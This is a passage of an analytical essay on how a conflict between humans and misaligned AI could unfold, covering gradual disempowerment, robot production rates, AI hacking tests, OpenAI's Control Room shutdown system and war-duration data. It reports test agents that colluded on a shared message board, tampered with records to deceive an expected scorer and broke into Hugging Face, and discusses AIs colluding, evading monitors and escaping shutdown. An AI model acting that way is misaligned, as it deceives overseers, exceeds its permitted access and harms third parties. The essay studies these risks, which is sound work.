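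AI could remove this dependence. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose business to a faster competitor. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that machines were about to acquire, so fewer people would be able to do the work. Rivalry would push governments to automate their armies and offices too. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Such a government can buy the loyalty of its elite and its army, and has less need to listen to everyone else.

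People would also gradually lose their means of resistance, all of which depend on someone needing their cooperation or being unable to stop them.

| Means of resistance | Why it can work now | What AI could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | Employers need workers | AIs do the work |
| Boycotts | Companies need people's spending | People have a much smaller share of the money |
| Withholding taxes | Governments live partly on what citizens earn | Governments tax the profits of AI companies |
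| Refusing orders | Police and armies consist of people | Machines carry out the orders |
| Mass protest | Governments cannot foresee or contain every uprising | Surveillance lets them stop unrest before it spreads |

At first, the economy might grow quickly and people might live comfortably on investments or a state income, though they would have lost influence relative to the machines. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many could not afford the necessities of life. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

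*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as unintended and caused by many parties. It also describes how a series of smaller disruptions could weaken a society until a critical event caused a catastrophe. People might later date their defeat to that event, such as a financial crash or a failure of the food supply, even though they had lost the ability to recover from it years earlier.

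None of the three periods of a war fits this process well, because nobody is hiding anything and nobody has to attack. Anyone who wanted to fight back would have trouble finding the enemy. Bombing a data centre might stop a hostile superintelligence, but here everyone could depend on that same data centre for their hospitals and income.

### Would people notice and stop it?

One objection is that people would see what was happening and use their remaining power to prevent it. Voters could, for instance, tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one part of society can weaken another. Citizens living on state payments would have enough to eat, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on their earnings. Companies that profited from AI could also spend money on changing the law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

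People might notice the problem and still fail to solve it, but this argument doesn't show that they would. Governments would still have a long time to respond, and voters who saw their jobs disappearing would have a strong motive to make them act. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that people would "not necessarily" coordinate in time. The outcome would again depend largely on whether rival countries could agree to hold back.

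*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This objection is strongest if the interruption comes early, while armies and governments still depend on people, because people would then keep most of their means of resistance. A later halt would not return the work that machines had already taken over.

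People could also revolt partway through, while many soldiers were still human. Under the bargaining model, though, they might wait too long. The declining side has a reason to fight at once if power shifts suddenly, but a slow shift lets it enjoy many comfortable years first. Each year, accepting slightly less influence might look better than starting a civil war. By the time life was bad enough to justify one, the rebels might face police and armies made up largely of machines.

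## How fast thinking could become physical power

Before machines could replace soldiers and police, someone would have to build the machines and the mines, power stations and workshops needed to keep them running. The main views on how a war would go differ first on whether this construction would take days or years. Some sceptics add that an AI that attacked before it was finished would destroy itself.

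### Could an AI survive its own victory?

AI Impacts argues that if an AI killed everyone in today's world, power stations would have no operators and nobody would replace broken parts.

Even with electricity, the AI's hardware would wear out. AI Impacts gives a lifespan of about five to seven years for a GPU, the kind of processor most advanced AI runs on. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are scattered across the world. Newcomers learn much of what the engineers know by working beside them, because it isn't written down, so an AI that had read every paper on chip-making would still be missing part of the method.

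Electricity would be the more urgent problem, because a power grid with no staff would probably fail within days or weeks, while processors might last for years.

All this assumes that the AI wants to survive. AI Impacts points out that an AI with long-term goals would have to survive to pursue them, while one without such goals would have less reason to seize the world. But some people kill others and then themselves, and a machine might do the same, in which case the war would be quick and total, with no winner.

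The argument is much weaker against military defeat, which could leave the engineers alive.

### Ways round the problem

An AI could wait until robots could do the work, as the one in AI 2027 does. AI Impacts replies that good robot hands would not be enough. Most people have hands that could repair a chip-making machine, but very few know how. An AI would have to practise a huge number of such skills before it could rely on them. People would also notice an AI running its own chip factory far more easily than one lying about its goals.

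People would notice these rehearsals, but they might welcome them. If a company announced that its AI had run a power station for a year without staff, its share price would probably rise. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. With such returns, businesses would carry out most of the AI's rehearsals for it. Waiting is therefore the best reply to AI Impacts, though the AI would have to hide its preparations for a long time.

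An AI in more of a hurry could keep some people working, by threats or persuasion. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need skilled people in many countries with different political beliefs. Those people would also need food, transport and doctors, so the AI would have to maintain a good part of society just to run a chip factory. Workers under this occupation would have many chances to sabotage it.

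The AI might also plan around the shortage. A reader who commented on the AI Impacts post accepted that an AI would need the earth to stay habitable for people for some time, but complained that the post overlooked obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI could run on a tenth of its processors and keep the rest switched off as spares. If each one lasted six years in use and did not age in storage, the supply would last sixty years. The AI would also need spare pumps and batteries, and solar panels to replace the grid. It would have far less computing power than before, but it could attack before it was self-sufficient, as long as it became so before its supplies ran out.

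### Ten doublings

How quickly a superhuman machine could gain physical power depends on how fast its robots could build more robots. One million capable robots would become about one billion after ten doublings. That would take ten years if their number doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months. A billion robots running around the clock would work about as many hours as four billion people with full-time jobs, which is roughly the whole human workforce.

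How fast the robots multiply matters more than how many there are at the start. If the number doubled every year, an AI that started with eight million robots instead of one million would reach one billion robots three years sooner. If it started with one million but doubled the number every six months, it would get there five years sooner.

The AI in AI 2027 attacks about two and a half years after it becomes superintelligent. In that time, a million robots would become about a billion if their number doubled every three months, but fewer than six million if it doubled every year. At the slower pace, an AI would have to either wait much longer or attack with a much smaller industry behind it.

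### How many robots there are

Nobody has a million robots that can do most human jobs. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts five million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones in 2025. Many are mechanical arms that repeat a few movements in one place. If the total kept growing by 9 per cent a year, it would double in about eight years.

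Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 per cent. The International Federation of Robotics expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029. At those rates, it would double in seven to fourteen years. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, are growing faster. The federation says that suppliers shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, up 24 per cent.

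Production of humanoid robots is growing fastest, from almost nothing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Complete figures for 2026 do not exist yet, but the same trend would give about 64,000. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity and few of the machines can do much useful work. They also estimate that manufacturers made 81,000 four-legged robots, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, and that most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners.

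### How fast could an automated industry grow?

These figures describe a world in which people still do most of the work. Binder asks what would happen if AI could do all of it. He starts from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aircraft maker needs aluminium, for instance, and an aluminium smelter needs electricity and ore. Other tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which the same economy can make. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the whole economy could grow if it reinvested its output.

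Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories need people to work in them, we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. An economy that could manufacture its own workers would not be limited by the supply of people. Even if it reinvested only half of its output in growth, it would double every 20 months.

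The calculation uses production methods from 2017 and assumes no new technology, so a superhuman AI might well do better. But it also assumes an AI that can do any human job, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. The first doublings would be slower, too. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Total production would at first take several years to double, because so few of the necessary machines exist.

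Denain and Rivière write that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car factory can be quicker. The scarcest parts, they say, are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if none go to other uses.

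Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2027 and everyone wanted them, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary managers and engineers would run the expansion, and they don't count robots building robots. Their estimate therefore covers the slow early years, and Binder's covers what could come next.

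| Time to double | Time for ten doublings | What grows at this pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 years | 80 years | The world's industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics |
| 20 months | About 17 years | An automated economy that reinvests half its output, in Binder's estimate |
| 1 year | 10 years | An automated economy that reinvests everything, in Binder's estimate |
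| 6 months | 5 years | Yearly output of humanoids from 2022 to 2025, as Denain and Rivière estimate it |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | No known industry; an example of very fast growth |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | Sable's molecular factories, in Yudkowsky and Soares's story |

The last row shows why the case for a sudden defeat depends so much on molecular machines. Bacteria can double in less than an hour, so such speed is physically possible. But bacteria only make more bacteria, and nobody knows how to build something that grows as quickly and can also make processors or weapons. An AI that had to use steel, motors and ordinary factories would be somewhere in the middle of the table.

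### Growing during a war

Binder's economy grows in peacetime, but in a war people could destroy some of the AI's industry. If they destroyed half of it during each doubling period, it would not grow overall. They would have to do this four times as often if the industry doubled every three months rather than every year.

People would also have a head start. Suppose that fighting broke out when they controlled a hundred times as much industry as the AI, and that neither side could damage the other's factories. If human industry did not grow, the AI's industry would have to double between six and seven times to catch up. That would take more than six and a half years, longer than the Second World War, if it doubled every year, and about 20 months if it doubled every three months.

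Humans would probably expand their own industry in such a war. Denain and Rivière found that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. The Americans did this largely by converting car factories and other plants, so growth that fast could not have lasted long. But for the first few years of a war, converting old factories might matter more than any robot's ability to copy itself. The side that held the factories at the start would have a great advantage.

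### Taking over machines that already exist

An AI might not need to build its own robots if it could take control of ours. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper, that millions of robots may one day be only "a software update away" from serving an enemy. If many machines had the same flaw, an attacker who found it could seize them all at once. The researchers focus mostly on hostile states and criminals, but they also mention a rogue AI. In their worst case, driverless vehicles, drones and other robots attack ports and fuel stores together and block the roads that emergency services need.

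The opening of a war could then be very fast, because the AI wouldn't need to build factories first. It would still have a supply problem. A hijacked car or drone can do a lot of damage, but it can't repair a transformer, and it needs to recharge from the grid that the attack may have wrecked. Humanoids that could do any manual job would be far more valuable to an AI, because they could fight and then keep the power on. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for particular tasks, with security designed in from the start, and banning some combinations of abilities. Such robots would have less commercial appeal than one that can do anything.

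### Breaking into a network

Hijacking machines depends on breaking into computers, and AI has recently become much better at that. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced models on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that imitated a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

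The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

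The test conditions helped the models in some ways and hindered them in others. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. No security team was monitoring or defending the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, although they had no passwords. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

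The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could break in from outside, avoid alert defenders, keep their access or do real damage. A simulated office is also very different from a robot factory or a missile base. But the speed and price would matter in a war. A thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000, and an AI with enough computers could make them all on the same day.

### Working in a laboratory

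Physical work has so far been much harder to speed up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also consult the leading AI models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safety filters. Each participant worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

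Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some manual skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

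The AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The people who had it got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

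The two results are not a direct comparison of digital and physical work, because the hacking models were more than a year newer and acted for themselves, while the laboratory models could only advise beginners. An AI that needed people to do its laboratory work would presumably look for experienced ones, and Hong and colleagues cite other research in which AI sped up the work of trained scientists. Better models and laboratory robots could narrow the gap further. Even then, some delay would remain however quickly the AI could think, because cells take time to grow and failed experiments have to start again.

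## Which side could act together in time

Most arguments for a quick defeat assume that AIs would cooperate with each other against humans. Karnofsky explicitly assumes this when he imagines hundreds of millions of copies working together. If those copies fought each other, or if some warned people, their numbers would be much less of an advantage. Humans would also have to agree on who was attacking them and what to do about it before it was too late.

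### Why AIs might cooperate

Many of the AIs in a war would probably be copies of one another, starting out with the same knowledge and habits. Human conspirators have to find out whom they can trust, which is slow and dangerous. A copy could make a good guess at what another would do by considering what it would do in the same position. Copies can also exchange long documents in seconds and work around the clock.

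But copies that want the same kind of thing may still conflict. Twins who both want the last slice of cake quarrel because their desires are identical. If each copy mainly wanted to keep itself running, the copies would compete for computers. If they all wanted the world arranged in the same way, it would not matter to them which copy did the arranging, and they might be more loyal to each other than the soldiers of any human army.

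AIs with different goals could still organise, as people with different goals do. Goldstein's bargaining model treats the AIs in a war as a single party. For that to be realistic, they would need a leader, a kind of government, or some other way to settle their disputes and keep agreements that one of them made on behalf of the rest. An AI territory, one of his suggestions for preventing war, would give them a place to develop such institutions. In the race ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals but make a deal without their governments' knowledge.

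### Why they might not

Rival companies train their AIs separately, and each company can watch or switch off its own. An AI that wanted to start a revolt would therefore have to recruit the others, sabotage them as Sable does, or win without them. Recruiting is risky because the first message to another company's AI reveals that there is a plot.

The conspirators would also have to agree on what would happen after they won. They would face the same commitment problem with each other that AIs and humans face, since the strongest AI might not share the planet as promised once humans were defeated. Suppose a weaker AI thinks the revolt has a 70 per cent chance of success, and that the leader would then have a 25 per cent chance of keeping its word. The weaker AI has only a 17.5 per cent chance of getting its share. It might do better to reveal the plot to people in return for a reward, if it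 trusted them more than it trusted the leader. AIs could avoid this problem by making binding commitments to each other, but nobody has shown that they can make them.

Some AIs might side with humans without any reward, because their makers succeeded in giving them goals compatible with ours. Even a few could make a difference by exposing a plot. If a plot involved 1,000 AIs and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret would be only 37 per cent. With 10,000 AIs, that chance would fall below 0.01 per cent.

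This calculation is much too optimistic if the AIs are copies, because copies in similar situations will tend to make the same choice for the same reasons. A thousand copies might be closer to one potential informer than to a thousand. Copies would therefore revolt together more reliably if the model is disposed to join a revolt, and would not revolt at all if it isn't. Many different AIs would be less likely to all join or all refuse.

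### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until recently, people could only use arguments like these to predict how a large group of AIs would organise itself without permission. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own.) OpenAI let three outside researchers study what had happened, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

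OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there and asked for ideas.

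Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. The agents often understood very terse messages immediately. METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar AIs doing the same or similar work.

OpenAI had disrupted an earlier message board without stopping agents from messaging each other. Agents were already leaving each other messages in the store in June, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. The company paused some evaluations, investigated and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were in contact again the next day.

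They were trying to pass their tests, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to every task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a check, so they could have handed in their answers and received full marks.

One agent became a kind of manager. It sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this manager.

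Some agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to tell the others how the tests worked. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little of their computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. But cooperation had limits. One agent came up with a way to send back information about the scorer after finishing a task, and several others tried it at some risk to themselves. The inventor decided that the risk was too high for the likely benefit, and deleted its own experiment a few minutes before submitting its work.

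The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. Agents suspected that the company's private files might contain clues about the scorer, and on 10 July one of them found working login details exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. By the afternoon, roughly 700 agents were taking part. METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined in. Agents took on specialised roles, and a few coordinated the rest.

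Hundreds of agents switched to a new target within half a day, with no prior plan and no commander who could punish them for refusing, which would be impressive for an army. They managed the details less well. One agent announced a plan and gave the others about forty seconds to object before it went ahead. Others overwrote work that a colleague had asked them to leave alone. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Good ideas also spread slowly. When the top level of the board became too crowded, one agent made itself a private mailbox that nobody ever used, and another agent had to reinvent the idea five hours later.

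The agents also depended on computers they did not control. At about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

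### Coordination without a wish for war

The incident is good evidence that current AIs can organise themselves quickly in large numbers when they have a common purpose. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would join a revolt, because an AI could do what these agents did without wanting power over anyone. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Where they tampered with records of their work, the reasoning METR saw was about deceiving the scorer, not people.

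The agents also gave up unusually little by cooperating. One agent passing its test did not make another more likely to fail, so most of the discoveries on the board could help everyone. A war would give AIs much more to quarrel about, because the winners would have to divide the world between them and the losers might lose everything.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The July attack fits the first finding and does not contradict the second.

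The agents' motive is not very reassuring, however. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway because they thought it would help their peers. Like Rendall and colleagues' dam builder, who has nothing against the ants, they were not hostile to Hugging Face, which seemed to have something they could use. A more capable group with a larger goal might treat a power company in the same way. The investigation leaves open whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

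The investigation also showed how hard it is for people to keep up. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing, and METR warns that these assistants were often unreliable. The researchers relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running on the exercises. In a real conflict, people might also have to rely on a closely related model to find out what a group of AIs was planning.

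One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligences do not give warning shots, but they could accept this description because the agents were far from superintelligent.

### A week without a suspect

In the spring of 2025, RAND researchers began testing how American officials might respond to a much worse attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Each run took two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

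The players first learned that a huge cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to recommend a response.

The second half of the exercise was set a week later. The players now got confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

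In every run, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected, and the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another.

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do | What this required of China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China would be a desirable member |
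| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI can spread | China's rapid cooperation is needed |

A government that doesn't know whether China or an AI attacked it can't easily send its fleet towards Taiwan and ask Beijing for help at the same time. Waiting for better evidence avoids the worst mistakes, but gives a rogue AI more time to spread. Acting on a guess could be worse. By mobilising against China when the attacker was an AI, the United States would alienate the country whose help it most needed, and perhaps start a second war. An AI that understood this might leave false evidence of a Chinese attack.

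An AI working at thirty times human speed, like Agent-3 in AI 2027, would get through about seven months of work in the week the committee spent waiting to learn who the enemy was. In July 2026, hundreds of the agents at OpenAI were attacking less than a day after one agent's discovery.

The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They could strengthen the defences of military communications and essential services, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But the players doubted that the government could carry out some of these measures. It had no good way to shut down only the riskiest machines, and officials would first have to find out which machines were in use and who had made them. Many might have come from foreign companies. Some players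 suggested building physical off switches into robots in advance, since an AI that had taken over a robot's software might ignore a remote command.

Once they knew they were fighting an AI, the players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and internet traffic, so officials might have no safe way to talk to companies or allies. All four groups thought that a back channel to China about rogue AI would help if the two governments set it up before a crisis. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage ordinary citizens to destroy dangerous machines. Some feared that crowds would smash equipment the country needed.

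The exercise shows that people who would gladly unite against a common enemy cannot do so until they know they have one. This weakness has little to do with intelligence or firepower. The exercise does not show that humans would lose, because its designers wrote the AI's moves in advance, so no player took the AI's side and no human decision could defeat it. They also decided that identifying the attacker would take a week, but a real investigation might take a day or might never reach a firm answer.

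### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who helped write both the exercise report and RAND's extinction study, later examined what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He told Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that in discussions of such cases "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three options that one country might conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

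The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the earth. The pulse could burn out electronics over a wide area, including some the AI needs. Nobody can say how well this would work without trying it, because buildings and modern devices give some protection, and large data centres may be among the better-protected places. Reaching most of the world would take a great many warheads. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to stay alive, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, it might recover sooner than people did. Vermeer thinks the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met at once.

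The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating its existing copies. But the internet has few central points of failure, because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it break. Much of the equipment is outside the United States, and private networks and satellites offer other routes. Some methods would disable services that people need to find their way around the internet but a clever AI could do without. A shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and armies. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise that work without the internet.

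The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised program. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of it. This option would do less damage to society than the other two, and Vermeer thinks it relatively more likely to work, but nobody has built such a program for this purpose. A hunter under full human control might be too restricted to beat an unrestricted opponent, while one with enough freedom to win might become a new danger. An important advantage of the hunter is that it could openly use entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to gather stolen computing power from many places.

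This last option brings back the question of whether AIs would cooperate with each other against us. A government's survival would depend on an AI's willingness to destroy other AIs. If that AI was a copy of the rogue model, or came from the same training process, it might side with it.

Vermeer suggests that a government might combine the methods, for example by releasing a hunter and then restricting the internet to slow the AI's spread. The order would matter, because a hunter that needed the internet to reach its targets would be of little use after a shutdown. He concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, even if leaders accept enormous damage, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential.

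His conclusion applies to the extreme case he chose to study. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. These could work well against an AI that had not spread far. He also points out that governments that had planned together beforehand would have better choices than a single country acting in a panic. The last resorts are poor, which is mainly a reason to expect that humans would do much better if they acted early.

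### Thirty-five seconds

People can act very fast if the AI is still on its maker's computers. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company tries to contain its models from training to release. One precaution is a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system tracks every research job in which a model is producing output, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

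A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how Control Room can stop a training job. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they can send the job's identification number to Control Room to have it stopped. The next time the job asks the model to produce something, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it is working again, so an AI could not keep itself running just by disabling Control Room.

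This is a real advantage for the human side. Even an agent that thinks thirty times as fast as a human gets less than 18 minutes of thought in 35 seconds. The sudden end of so many runs on 12 July also shows that a group of agents can collapse completely when its computers stop running them, whatever the cause was in that case.

But the 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. If OpenAI had given the order to stop when the message board appeared on 8 July, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. By early on 12 July, the agents had already reached private records, and stopping them could not have undone that. METR's June report also found that the monitoring systems then in use varied in quality, and that an AI could disable or fool some of them.

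Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs. 凤凰网 reports that it reaches all the jobs involving the most advanced models and is being extended to others. The models that customers use have separate emergency arrangements. Control Room could not stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers, a program that an agent had left on another company's server, or a rival company's AI.

If several companies' AIs were plotting together, stopping one company's models might only warn the rest. Governments would need every leading company to have a similar switch and to use it at about the same time. Each company would lose customers and research time by stopping, and would worry that its competitors had not stopped. The AIs at OpenAI took a few hours to agree on a message board, and it is not obvious that the companies could agree to switch off all the AIs as quickly.

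## What past wars show about speed and decisiveness

People have never fought a war against machines, so the only wars to learn from are those between people. Some ended within a week, others outlasted the leaders who started them, and in several a tiny force brought down an empire.

### How long wars last

Researchers usually start from the Correlates of War data, which list wars between states that killed at least 1,000 soldiers. *Durations of wars* (freerangestats.info, 2026), by a self-described amateur in military history, calculates from these data that the median war between 1823 and 2003 lasted 139 days. The mean was higher, at 408 days, because a few wars lasted for years. The shortest was the four-day Football War between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, and the longest was the main phase of the Vietnam War, at just over ten years. Wars did not become noticeably shorter or longer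 over the period. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives a higher mean of 2.1 years for the 38 wars between states since 1946, but with so few wars, one or two very long ones can raise the mean a great deal.

A war that gets through its first weeks tends to continue. The war of the United States and Israel against Iran, then 74 days old, prompted the 2026 calculation. About a third of past wars had ended by that point. The rest had a median total length of 261 days. That left 187 days to go, which is longer than the median length of all the wars, because the one-sided wars had already ended. Organised human resistance that lasted two or three months would be some evidence that the machines had no quick way to win.

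But the data leave out many of the most lopsided conflicts. Britain's war against Zanzibar in 1896 lasted about forty minutes and killed too few people to be included. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in a few days in June 1940 with hardly any fighting. A side that sees no chance of winning often gives in, as the bargaining model predicts, so a list of wars mostly contains wars in which both sides thought they had some reason to fight. If a superhuman AI were as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, Zanzibar might be a better precedent than the median war.

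### What makes a war shorter

D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam studied why some wars last longer than others in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996). They used hazard analysis, which estimates how likely a war is to end at each moment, given that it has lasted until then. They expected strategy, terrain, military capabilities and type of government to affect a war's length, and the data supported their main arguments. Military and strategic conditions predicted length better than whether the countries were democracies.

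They also found that strategic surprise had little effect on average. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in 1941 and was still fighting more than three and a half years later, while the war that began with Egypt's surprise attack on Israel in 1973 lasted less than three weeks. The finding counts against the idea that surprise alone would make an AI's war short. But Yudkowsky has in mind an attack that disables the enemy's whole army and government at once. No surprise attack in the data did that, and the one on Pearl Harbor, for example, left the United States with its shipyards.

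Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, studied 104 wars between states and found that the side that starts a war tends to do worse the longer the war lasts. An AI that knew this would have another reason to wait until it could win quickly. But a war may be long because the attacker's plan has already failed, so the finding doesn't show that humans should try to drag the war out.

None of these results is precise. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* corrected errors in the reported accuracy of Bennett and Stam's model, though the model still predicted better than a naive guess. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* concluded that more than 30 per cent of the 95 wars in the data had at least one basic entry that needed correcting, such as who started the war or who won.

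### When the weak side wins

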